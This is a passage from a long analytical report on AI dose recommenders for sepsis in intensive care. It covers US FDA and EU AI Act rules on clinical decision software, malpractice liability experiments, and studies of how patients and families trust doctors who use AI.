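Habli and colleagues also propose that developers keep updating the safety case with evidence from real use. A safety case is a document in which developers argue, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a defined use, and most are static. Updating it would make it hard for a developer who had received repeated reports of a fault to claim ignorance.

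### When American law treats advice as a device

Whether a doctor can check a program's advice also matters in American law, but for deciding which software to regulate. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets this exclusion. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, found no fundamental deregulatory shift.

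Software falls outside the definition of a device only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
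4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA takes the third criterion to mean that software should offer information and options. A program that recommends one specific treatment fails it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices.

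For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving doctors a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the program, and telling them which data it needs and whether any of the patient's data are missing or unexpected. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. It cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The claim is plausible, but none of the intensive care experiments described earlier varied the time pressure on doctors, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

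The guidance does not mention sepsis dose recommenders, but one like the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device. It would probably fail the first criterion because it uses repeated readings of heart rate and blood pressure, and the FDA counts even hourly heart rate readings from a patient's record as a pattern. It fails the third because it recommends a single dose. The exception for single recommendations does not apply, because trials have not shown that either fluid or noradrenaline is the only appropriate choice for the woman with sepsis. The program also fails the fourth criterion, because her blood pressure is 58 and the decision is urgent. The FDA's own examples of devices include an alarm for sepsis and a program that recommends an antidote to patients at high risk of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug.

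A developer might try to avoid regulation by redesigning the program. The FDA's examples of software that could fall outside the definition of a medical device include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and recommends several options for intravenous fluid. A sepsis program might also fall outside the definition if it offered several plans once a day, based on isolated measurements, and doctors had time to review the reasons. A program that advised on the next hour's vasopressor would still count as a device.

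Use in intensive care does not settle the question by itself. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online meeting in March, an official said that software giving risk scores for ICU patients could avoid enforcement if it failed only the third criterion. The official also said that a program built on a language model could meet the fourth criterion if it gave doctors enough means to review the basis of its advice. A fluent explanation may not be enough for such a review, since the trained doctors in Pakistan did worse when their chatbot's advice contained errors.

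Research on sepsis also gives little support for preferring several options to one. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors who saw a list of options chose no better than those who saw a single recommendation.

If a program counts as a medical device, its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, so someone outside the hospital examines the evidence. If the program is exempt, the hospital and its doctors may have to judge that evidence themselves.

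### Human oversight in the European Union

In the United States, a program that doctors can check may escape regulation as a medical device. The EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, and the makers must still meet the Act's other requirements.

Article 14 requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. Makers must also enable users to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

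Evidence on trained doctors suggests that awareness alone may achieve little. The duty to provide support could matter more. Courts or regulators may have to decide whether a hospital has met that duty if it leaves its doctors too little time to check the advice.

In Europe, a dose recommender also comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Industry associations wanted the AI requirements to apply to devices only through medical device law. According to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, negotiators did not adopt this approach in their May 2026 agreement, so both sets of rules apply. Only a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves, such as some in the lowest risk class, may fall outside the high-risk rules. Software that recommends vasopressor doses is very unlikely to be among them.

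The high-risk duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2028 date applies to a sepsis dose recommender. It is a year later than the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

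"Stand-alone" here refers to uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as employment and education, so a dose recommender does not count as stand-alone merely because it runs as a separate program on its own computer. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the scope of that period. After August 2028, a hospital could therefore still be using an older program that does not have to comply with Article 14 until its maker significantly changes the design.

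### Negligence in both directions

When a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor was negligent. In the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Whether there was a breach depends largely on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done.

A doctor could breach this duty by relying uncritically on software or by refusing, without justification, to use a validated tool. Either can be negligent under Italian law, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026). Responsibility for clinical decisions remains largely with the doctor, but a hospital that oversaw the software badly or a manufacturer whose software was defective can also be liable.

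No sepsis dose recommender has yet performed well enough in trials to make a doctor look unreasonable for refusing its advice. So for now, doctors probably face more legal risk from following bad advice than from ignoring the program. When the guideline allows either more fluid or an early vasopressor, either choice would also be hard to prove negligent. The legal risk is probably greatest when a doctor accepts an extreme dose or overlooks an obvious danger, such as fluid on the lungs that shows on a scan.

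Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would increase their risk of liability, because the law favours standard care. Jurors may see such cases differently. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would react to a case of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer.

About 2,000 American adults took part in March 2020. Each read about a doctor whose hospital routinely used an AI program to advise on doses. The program recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension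 questions, but the results held when they included everyone.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

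The table shows the average ratings. A higher number means that participants thought the decision more reasonable, which suggests a lower risk of liability.

| Program's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
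| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In 2020, Americans rated the same dose as more reasonable when the program had recommended it. The standard dose scored 5.77 if the doctor followed the program and 4.55 if the doctor overruled it. The unusual dose scored 5.09 and 3.87. Following the program therefore raised the score by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised it by only 0.68. In the newer American sample, these effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points, but following the program still had the larger effect.

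Doctors who rejected standard advice received the lowest average rating in all four samples. When the program recommended the unusual dose, rejecting that advice did not clearly protect doctors. Americans in 2020 slightly preferred doctors who accepted it, and the newer study found no meaningful difference in any group.

In the experiment, the patient always came to harm, so doctors who accepted the advice had followed a bad recommendation and those who rejected it had turned down a good one. Overall, participants were more forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice than of those who rejected good advice.

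Tobia and colleagues find this encouraging for the use of AI, since the fear of lawsuits may not stop doctors from following its advice. But this could also weaken a safeguard for patients, because doctors who expect to be blamed for departing from standard advice have a reason to follow it even when a patient is an exception. Suppose a program recommends the guideline's usual first dose of fluid for a patient whose lungs are already full of fluid. The doctor rightly refuses, but the patient dies anyway. A jury might hold the refusal against the doctor because both the program and the guideline had recommended fluid.

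However, the ratings are limited evidence of how a court would decide. Only one of the 16 averages is below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards thinking that a reasonable doctor could have made almost any of these decisions. They read one short story and heard no expert witnesses. The German doctors all worked at university hospitals and may judge differently from court-appointed experts. The story also involved one clear standard dose and a program in routine use. Jurors might give less weight to an experimental program, or to any program used for septic shock, which has no single standard dose.

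A hospital's records could also affect such a case. An override log shows when a doctor rejected advice that later looked right, so doctors may become reluctant to overrule the program. The reason recorded with each override would help a doctor defend a sound refusal. If the hospital also required a reason for accepting advice to give large or irreversible treatments, doctors could not avoid explaining themselves by agreeing with the program.

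### Protection for patients or a shift of blame

Leaving the decision with the doctor has advantages for patients. The doctor may be the only person able to stop a dangerous dose at the time, and having to answer for the result gives them a reason to check the dose. Habli and colleagues argue that accountability helps to prevent complacency and supports patients' trust. The family also has someone who can explain why the patient received the treatment.

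However, the doctor has little control over the program. Other people chose its training data and reward, decided when to update it, and set the number of doctors on duty. Some doctors in other fields expect to take the blame anyway. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that a psychiatrist who trusted a program would still be at fault if the patient then died by suicide.

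Blaming doctors may also do little to prevent mistakes. In the earlier invented example, 7.5 dangerous doses reached patients for every 1,000 recommendations. If fear of a lawsuit cut the share of unsafe advice that doctors miss in hard cases from 60% to 50%, that number would fall only to 6.4. If the program gave no advice in those cases, it would fall to 0.9. The developer, not the doctor, can make that change, but has less reason to pay for it if doctors are held liable for the program's mistakes.

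The doctor's final say protects patients only when the doctor has the time, information and authority to refuse the AI's advice. Otherwise, it mainly shifts blame onto the doctor. A hospital can find out which is happening by measuring how much time doctors have to review each recommendation and asking them to explain why they accepted particular ones. Its contract with the developer can also state who answers for faults in the software, the data connection and updates.

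The difference matters most for software that is exempt from regulation in the United States because its maker intends doctors to review the advice independently. If in doubt, the FDA may ask for evidence from usability tests, but it has no specific recommendations on what those tests should involve. Doctors might understand the program's reasons when tested in a quiet room but have no time to read them during a four-minute visit to each patient. Neither the regulator nor the doctor would then have properly checked the advice before it reached the patient.

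## How patients judge doctors who use AI

Most research on how patients judge doctors who use AI comes from outside intensive care, and most of it involves members of the public imagining that they are patients. Participants usually read a short story about a consultation, called a vignette, and then rate the doctor. Researchers change one detail, such as what the software does, to see how much it affects the ratings. But the participants are not ill, have never met the doctor and lose nothing by giving a harsh rating. These experiments can suggest which uses of AI might trouble patients, but they cannot show how many people would object in an intensive care unit.

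### Suggesting a diagnosis or marking an image

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) describes two preregistered German experiments. In the first, 489 people each read four stories about eye clinics: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, an assessment of disease risk and a check-up for glaucoma. The doctor worked without AI, used software that only marked features in images of the retina, or used software that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor made the final decision in every version.

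Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when the software marked features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Trust was significantly lower when the software suggested a diagnosis than in the other two conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. The doctor either looked at it together with the images or gave an opinion on the images before seeing the output.

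| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Marked features, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Marked features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis again lowered trust when the doctor saw it straight away. When the doctor assessed the case first, the gap between software that suggested a diagnosis and software that only marked features was no longer significant. Software that only marked features scored higher than no AI, which it had not done in the first experiment.

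Willingness to follow the advice varied less. In the first experiment, it did not differ significantly between versions. In the second, it was lower when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis straight away than in either version with marked features, but it was not significantly lower than without AI.

Participants' comments help explain the results. Many worried that a doctor would rely too much on the software, and several wanted the doctor to form an opinion without being "primed by the AI's suggestion". Making doctors commit to a plan before they see a program's advice is meant to address these concerns. This procedure has had mixed effects on doctors' decisions, but patients may find it reassuring even where it does not improve their care.

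The doctor's openness may have mattered as much as forming a judgement before consulting the AI. One participant found the AI's contribution positive "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". If a doctor commits to a plan on a computer but never mentions it, the patient doesn't have this reason to feel reassured.

Whether a doctor reviews a case before seeing the AI's advice could also affect how people judge the doctor after something goes wrong. Schaffernak and colleagues cite an experiment with an imaginary malpractice case, in which a doctor had disagreed with correct AI advice about a scan. Laypeople judged the doctor more harshly if the doctor had read the scan only once, with the advice already visible, than if the doctor had first read it without the advice.

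The participants differed from typical hospital patients. Their average age was about 25, around 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time. The researchers excluded people who gave wrong answers about how the doctor had used AI. This removed about 15% of respondents in the first experiment and 22% in the second. The results for trust were similar when the researchers included them, but the errors suggest that many readers barely notice details that researchers consider important.

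The stories also left out what the AI had concluded and whether the doctor agreed, so they don't show how patients react when a doctor overrules a program. A program that recommends drug doses for sepsis resembles the software that suggested a diagnosis, because it gives the doctor an answer, while a chart of the patient's fluid intake is closer to a marked image. If the same pattern holds in intensive care, patients would find the program harder to accept than the chart. However, none of the stories involved drug doses or a patient close to death.

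### When a mention of AI lowers ratings

Some researchers have found that people lose trust even when a doctor checks everything the AI produces. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed all their participants the same written answers to questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told one group that a doctor had written the answers, another that a chatbot had, and a third, truthfully, that a doctor had revised and added to a chatbot's text.

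In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, participants rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved. Telling them that a doctor had revised the AI's answer made no difference to the ratings. The second experiment, with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom, had the same result, and participants were also less willing to follow advice if they believed AI was involved. They found the answers equally easy to understand under all three descriptions.

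These effects were small. In the first experiment, participants rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the advice involving AI by just under 0.3 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a doctor had written the answers would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors. One version did not mention AI, while the others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the doctor's trustworthiness at an average of 3.88 when the advertisement did not mention AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did. They also rated doctors who used AI as less competent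 and less empathetic.

Other experiments found no such loss. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) showed that people were reluctant to use health care provided by AI, but in its last study this reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

The experiment closest to intensive care also found no significant overall loss of trust. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024), 398 current and former patients of a Dutch hospital read one of two stories in April 2019. In one, they imagined being the parents of a baby with possible sepsis in a newborn intensive care unit. The other was about a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor recommended treatment either with or without the help of a decision support system.

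In the story about the baby, the median rating of the doctor's competence was 5.6 out of 7 with the system and 5.8 without it. For integrity, which included honesty and care with medical data, the medians were 6.0 and 6.3. Both differences could be due to chance. In the arthritis story, there was no sign of lower ratings with the system.

That is weak evidence that AI does no harm to trust in such a unit. Only 185 people read the story about the baby, so the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting a loss as large as the loss in reliability that Reis and colleagues found in 2024. Test readers had also found this story harder to identify with than the one about arthritis, so the participants' ratings may be a poor guide to how parents would respond if their own baby were in intensive care.

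Women who read about the baby rated the doctor's competence and integrity significantly lower when the doctor used the system, while men did not. This difference may be real, but Zondag and colleagues also looked for differences by age, education, trust in health care and trust in technology, for three kinds of trust in two stories. With that many comparisons, one or two can look significant by chance.

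### Why the results differ

The wording probably explains part of the disagreement. Reis and colleagues described a chatbot whose text a doctor had revised, which makes the chatbot the main author. In the eye clinic stories, the doctor saw the patient and made the decision. A patient could reasonably think that the doctor who revised the text had contributed much less. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted the combination of doctor and AI more after being assured that humans would remain in charge of the decision.

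Trust also depends on what the AI does, as the difference between marking an image and suggesting a diagnosis shows. But the task cannot explain why trust also fell when advertisements said the doctor used AI for administration, because software that schedules appointments or handles paperwork is unlikely to bias a diagnosis. Readers may have thought that a doctor who advertises AI cares more about technology than about patients. The advertisements also gave them little other information about the doctor, whereas the eye clinic stories described an examination.

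The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In the second German experiment, trust in the doctor's decision was 0.64 points lower when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis straight away than when the doctor saw marked features straight away, but only 0.30 points lower than when the doctor did not use AI. In the advertisement research, the comparison version did not mention AI. A version that praised other equipment, such as a new ultrasound machine, would have shown whether people object to AI in particular or to any talk of technology.

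### The fear of being treated as an average case

Longoni and colleagues proposed that people resist medical AI partly because of uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to them. A patient might accept that a program is accurate for most people but doubt that it can take their own history and circumstances into account.

People who saw themselves as more unique were more resistant to medical AI, and a statistical analysis suggested that concern about AI overlooking what is unique about each person explained at least part of the resistance. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or asked people to choose care for somebody else.

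Schaffernak and colleagues measured the concern more directly. Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7, including "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account". In the first experiment, the average rating was 2.96 without AI, 2.93 when the AI marked features and 3.24 when it suggested a diagnosis. In the second, the average was 2.93 without AI and 3.46 when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis straight away.

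All of these averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to disagree that the provider would overlook their circumstances. The effect in the first experiment was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had misunderstood how the doctor used AI. Because the statement is about the medical provider rather than the machine, the higher scores suggest that participants expected a doctor who had seen a suggested diagnosis to be less attentive to them.

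The concern that AI overlooks a patient's particular circumstances is partly justified for the AI Clinician, which recommends the same dose for everyone in the same state, whatever outcomes they would accept. A hurried doctor can overlook them too, but patients may be less likely to suspect it. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports that people resist medical AI because they find algorithms hard to understand and overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions.

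A hospital could exploit the effect of the word "personalised" in a brochure. It could apply the word to the AI Clinician's advice because the advice draws on each patient's own data, without mentioning that each recommendation is given to many patients. This might raise patients' trust without making the treatment fit them any better.

Evidence that a program works is a better reason for trust, and it influences people. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) clarified in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that their earlier finding applies when all else is equal, and that people also weigh other features of their care. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports an American survey in which 52.9% of people overall chose a human doctor over a clinic that used AI for diagnosis.

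Participants were more likely to choose the AI clinic if their own doctor told them that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. The odds ratio was 1.48, which would raise the share choosing AI from 45% to about 55%. A promise that staff would listen to the patient's preferences and values had a smaller effect (odds ratio 1.27). Doctors cannot yet honestly make the accuracy claim about an AI that recommends doses for sepsis.

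### What hospital patients want

The largest survey, reported in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 13,806 adult patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. About half were visiting radiology departments. Participants had to be able to complete the questionnaire on their own, which would rule out almost everyone on a ventilator.

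One question asked patients to suppose that AI and doctors were about equally accurate, and to choose who should make a diagnosis.

| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| AI and doctors together, with doctors making the final decision | 72.9% |
| AI and doctors together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and doctors together, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% |
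| AI alone | 4.4% |

About 79% therefore wanted doctors to have the final say, and most of those also wanted them to use AI. The question didn't cover what patients would prefer if the AI were better. When Busch and colleagues asked patients whether they would trust a "highly accurate" AI to make a vital decision for them, 42.9% agreed. Many patients may want a doctor in charge because they doubt that AI is more accurate, and could change their minds if a trial showed that it was.

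Patients were less willing to accept AI for more severe illnesses. About 89% accepted some use of it for minor illnesses such as a cold, 61% for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34% for severe cases such as cancer or traffic accidents. The clinicians surveyed in Atlanta were also less willing to trust AI for critically ill patients.

Only 34% of respondents accepted AI for severe diseases such as cancer, but the question did not specify whether the AI would assist a doctor or replace one. The answers also changed with the wording, with 54.6% positive about certified software that diagnoses cancer and 67.9% in favour of doctors having certified AI software available as a second opinion. The 34% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many patients would accept a decision aid in intensive care.

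Patients in worse health were more sceptical of AI. Of those who described their health as very good, 50.4% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health. But only 196 people in very poor health answered, and about two-thirds of that group attended hospitals in the Global South, compared with about a third of the whole sample. The link between poor health and scepticism remained after the researchers allowed for differences between hospitals. They suggest that depression or bad experiences of health care might partly explain it.

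About 70% of patients also preferred a highly accurate AI with understandable reasoning to a more accurate one whose reasoning nobody could follow. The question gave no figures, so the result does not show how many extra deaths or missed diagnoses they would accept in return for an explanation.

In the study by Busch and colleagues, staff handed out questionnaires or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms. The sample was therefore not random, and patients with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold for hospital patients in general.

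### Trust, willingness and behaviour

Patients, like doctors, can follow advice they distrust, so their ratings of trust may not predict what they do. Researchers have measured stated trust and willingness far more often than behaviour.

| Study | Trust or attitudes | Stated willingness | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffernak and colleagues | Yes | To follow the advice | None |
| Reis and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | To follow the advice | Saving a link |
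| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | To book an appointment | None |
| Zondag and colleagues | Yes | One statement within the competence scale | None |
| Busch and colleagues | Yes | To choose a hospital or clinic that uses AI | None |

Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust in their experiments because every story ended with a worrying result that needed treatment. Following the advice was therefore the cautious choice, even for someone who disliked the AI. They cite a study of breast screening in which people trusted an AI's reading less than a doctor's but were still willing to have a biopsy on its advice. Most of Schaffernak's participants were already willing to follow the doctor, which left little room for differences, and the researchers measured willingness with a single question.

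Advice against treatment might produce a different result. If a doctor says that a patient needs no more fluid and a program has recommended the same, a distrustful relative cannot treat agreeing as the safe choice. The content of the advice may matter more than who gives it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, found that people rated advice from a nurse as more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive made more difference. Stopping fluid when a patient produces little urine can be the right treatment but seem wrong to a relative, whether or not AI is involved.

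The little evidence on behaviour is mixed. At the end of their second 2024 experiment, Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the fictitious service that had supposedly written the advice. Of those who thought a doctor had written it, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who thought a chatbot had and 22.9% of those who thought both had. Neither AI group differed significantly from the doctor group, although participants had said they were less willing to follow advice that involved AI. Saving a link may show only curiosity, since it doesn't commit anyone to a treatment.

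*Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) cites work by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a human provider. In that work AI replaced the doctor, so the difference does not establish whether patients would avoid a doctor who uses a decision aid.

A sedated patient in intensive care receives noradrenaline without choosing to take it, so they can't act on doubts by ignoring a prescription, as an eye clinic patient can. Any loss of trust would have to show in other ways, such as a relative refusing consent to a procedure or asking for another doctor's opinion. None of these studies counted such events.

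## Families of intensive care patients: trust and disclosure

When a patient is sedated, a relative usually has to decide whether to trust the doctor. The daughter of the woman with sepsis met the intensive care team three days ago, after her mother's unexpected admission. She did not choose the doctor and cannot easily choose another, because moving a patient who depends on a ventilator is dangerous. Anxiety, depression and stress are common among relatives at admission, according to *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment*, and some later develop post-traumatic stress disorder or complicated grief.

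In other areas of medicine, trust can grow over years of appointments. *Surrogate Trust in the Intensive Care Unit* (Kazi, Chun and colleagues, 2025) points out that intensive care doctors often meet the family for the first time during the crisis, and that the number of specialists involved can add to misunderstandings. A relative must depend on these doctors whether or not she trusts them, so her agreement to a treatment is weak evidence that she does.

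### Trust in doctors and in the health system

Kazi and colleagues measured trust among 27 surrogates of ventilated patients in a 17-bed unit in Philadelphia between November 2021 and April 2024. Each surrogate completed two questionnaires in the first three days after admission, one about the patient's doctors and the other about the health care system, and neither mentioned AI.

The first questionnaire measures trust and the second measures distrust. The table shows both scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with the distrust scores reversed so that a higher number always means more trust.

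| | Competence | Values | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's doctors | 4.41 | 4.16 | 4.24 |
| The health care system | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.86 |

Surrogates trusted the doctors more than the system, and trusted the competence of both more than their values, such as honesty and putting patients first. The comparison between doctors and system is rough because the two questionnaires contain different questions. The average trust scores may also be too high, because only 27 of the 83 surrogates the researchers approached took part, and people who distrust a hospital are probably less willing to join its study.

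Answers to individual questions varied more. Surrogates gave their highest score, 4.67, to the statement that the doctors were well qualified, and their lowest, 3.81, to the statement that the doctors would tell them about a mistake. They distrusted the system most over putting money above patients' needs.

These results suggest two problems for a hospital that hopes AI will reassure families. Telling the daughter that a program makes the doctor's doses more accurate addresses only the doctor's competence, which families already tend to trust. She may also think the hospital bought the program to save money, in which case she might trust it no more than she trusts the system. The pilot did not test either possibility.

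### What happens in a family meeting

Doctors can gain some trust in a single conversation. Lincoln, Buddadhumaruk and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Shared Decision-Making During Family Meetings and Surrogates’ Trust*, studied 369 surrogates of 204 patients in 13 American ICUs between 2008 and 2012. The patients could not make decisions and were at high risk of death or severe disability. Surrogates rated their trust in the doctor on a scale from 5 to 25 immediately before and after a recorded meeting.

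Trust rose by an average of 0.91 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), after adjustment for other factors. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes, so the effect was small. The researchers then checked the transcripts for four things a doctor might do:

- ask what the surrogate understood about the illness
- explain the surrogate's role in decisions
- offer emotional support
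- ask about the patient's values and preferences

Each one was associated with a further rise of 0.37 points, or about 1.5 points for all four. The researchers also looked for explanations of the patient's condition or prognosis, but these occurred in 98.5% of meetings, so there were almost no meetings without them for comparison.

The study does not prove that asking about values creates trust. Doctors who ask may also be warmer or less rushed, and the study had no comparison group of surrogates who went without a meeting. Surrogates answered straight after the conversation, so some of the gain may have faded by the next day. Still, the findings fit those from Philadelphia, where trust in doctors' values was the weaker kind of trust. A doctor who uses the meeting to describe how a program works leaves less time for the questions about values that were associated with greater trust.

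### What families say about AI

Parents of newborn babies discussed AI in intensive care in the focus groups for *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*. Some said they had learned about medical decisions days after staff made them, and one recalled having little idea what to ask. Many would have liked more information throughout, and they wanted the same for any use of AI.

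*Health Care Professionals' and Parents' Perspectives on the Use of AI* reports on software to monitor babies' pain. Parents and staff supported it but worried about its accuracy and about staff relying on it too much. Most parents wanted to choose whether to see the readings in real time, since constant monitoring could affect parents differently. A live pain score might reassure one parent but keep another watching it all night.

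Parents outside intensive care also have mixed feelings. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* includes a survey of 650 families, of whom 82% felt positive about AI as a tool to support clinicians and 61% reported anxiety about AI in medicine, so at least 43% must have felt both. In *Between Hope and Skepticism*, parents of chronically ill children accepted AI for reminders and alerts but wanted a clinician to take responsibility for serious decisions.

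None of these studies asked an adult patient's relatives about AI advice on drug doses. The participants' answers make it likely that many families would accept such advice if a doctor remained responsible, and that many would want to be told about it. The answers cannot show what share of families would object, or whether the daughter would react as a parent does. A parent usually decides by what is best for the child, but the daughter has to work out what her mother would have wanted.

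### The same advice in two forms

How the doctor describes the program may matter as much as whether the family hears about it. In the viewpoint article *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care*, Teng, Tsuei and colleagues (2026) argue that the same AI estimate can build trust or deepen distress, depending on whether the doctor presents it as a "supportive input" alongside the patient's values or as a "computer verdict". They offer no data, but the woman with sepsis can illustrate the difference.

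Suppose the program recommends noradrenaline and no more fluid. A hurried doctor tells the daughter, "We have a computer program that has learned from thousands of patients with sepsis. It says your mother needs noradrenaline, so we're starting that now."

Both sentences may be true, but the daughter learns nothing about why her mother needs the drug. If she has doubts, she seems to be disputing the experience of thousands of patients. She may also wonder whether the doctor has made any decision.

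Another doctor gives the same drug and says: "Your mother's blood pressure is still too low after two litres of fluid. Her heart is weak, and more fluid could collect in her lungs, so I want to start a drug that tightens her blood vessels. A computer program that compares her with earlier patients suggests the same, but I would recommend the drug even without it. You told me she would want a chance to get home, but not months on machines. This drug doesn't commit her to that. If her kidneys fail, we'll need to talk again about what she would accept."

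This takes well under a minute. It gives the daughter reasons she can question and keeps the program in a minor role. She also learns which later decision will depend on her mother's values.

The second version is honest only if the doctor would have recommended the drug anyway. If she had planned to give more fluid and changed her mind because of the program, she should say so, perhaps adding that it made her look again at the heart scan. If she has not checked the dose, the second version is worse than the first, because it describes a judgement that nobody made.

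Disagreement between the doctor and the program is harder to explain. Suppose the program recommends another litre of fluid and the doctor refuses because a scan shows fluid on the lungs. If the doctor tells the patient's daughter, the daughter learns that the doctor checks the program's advice. But if her mother dies, the daughter may spend years wondering whether the program was right. The doctor may also fear a lawsuit, since potential jurors in experiments were hardest on doctors who rejected a program's standard advice.

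A doctor might be tempted to mention the AI program only when its advice matches her own judgement. Families would then hear only about agreement, which would give them too much confidence in both the doctor and the program. A hospital can avoid this by applying the same disclosure rule whether or not the doctor followed the advice.

### Whether to tell, and when

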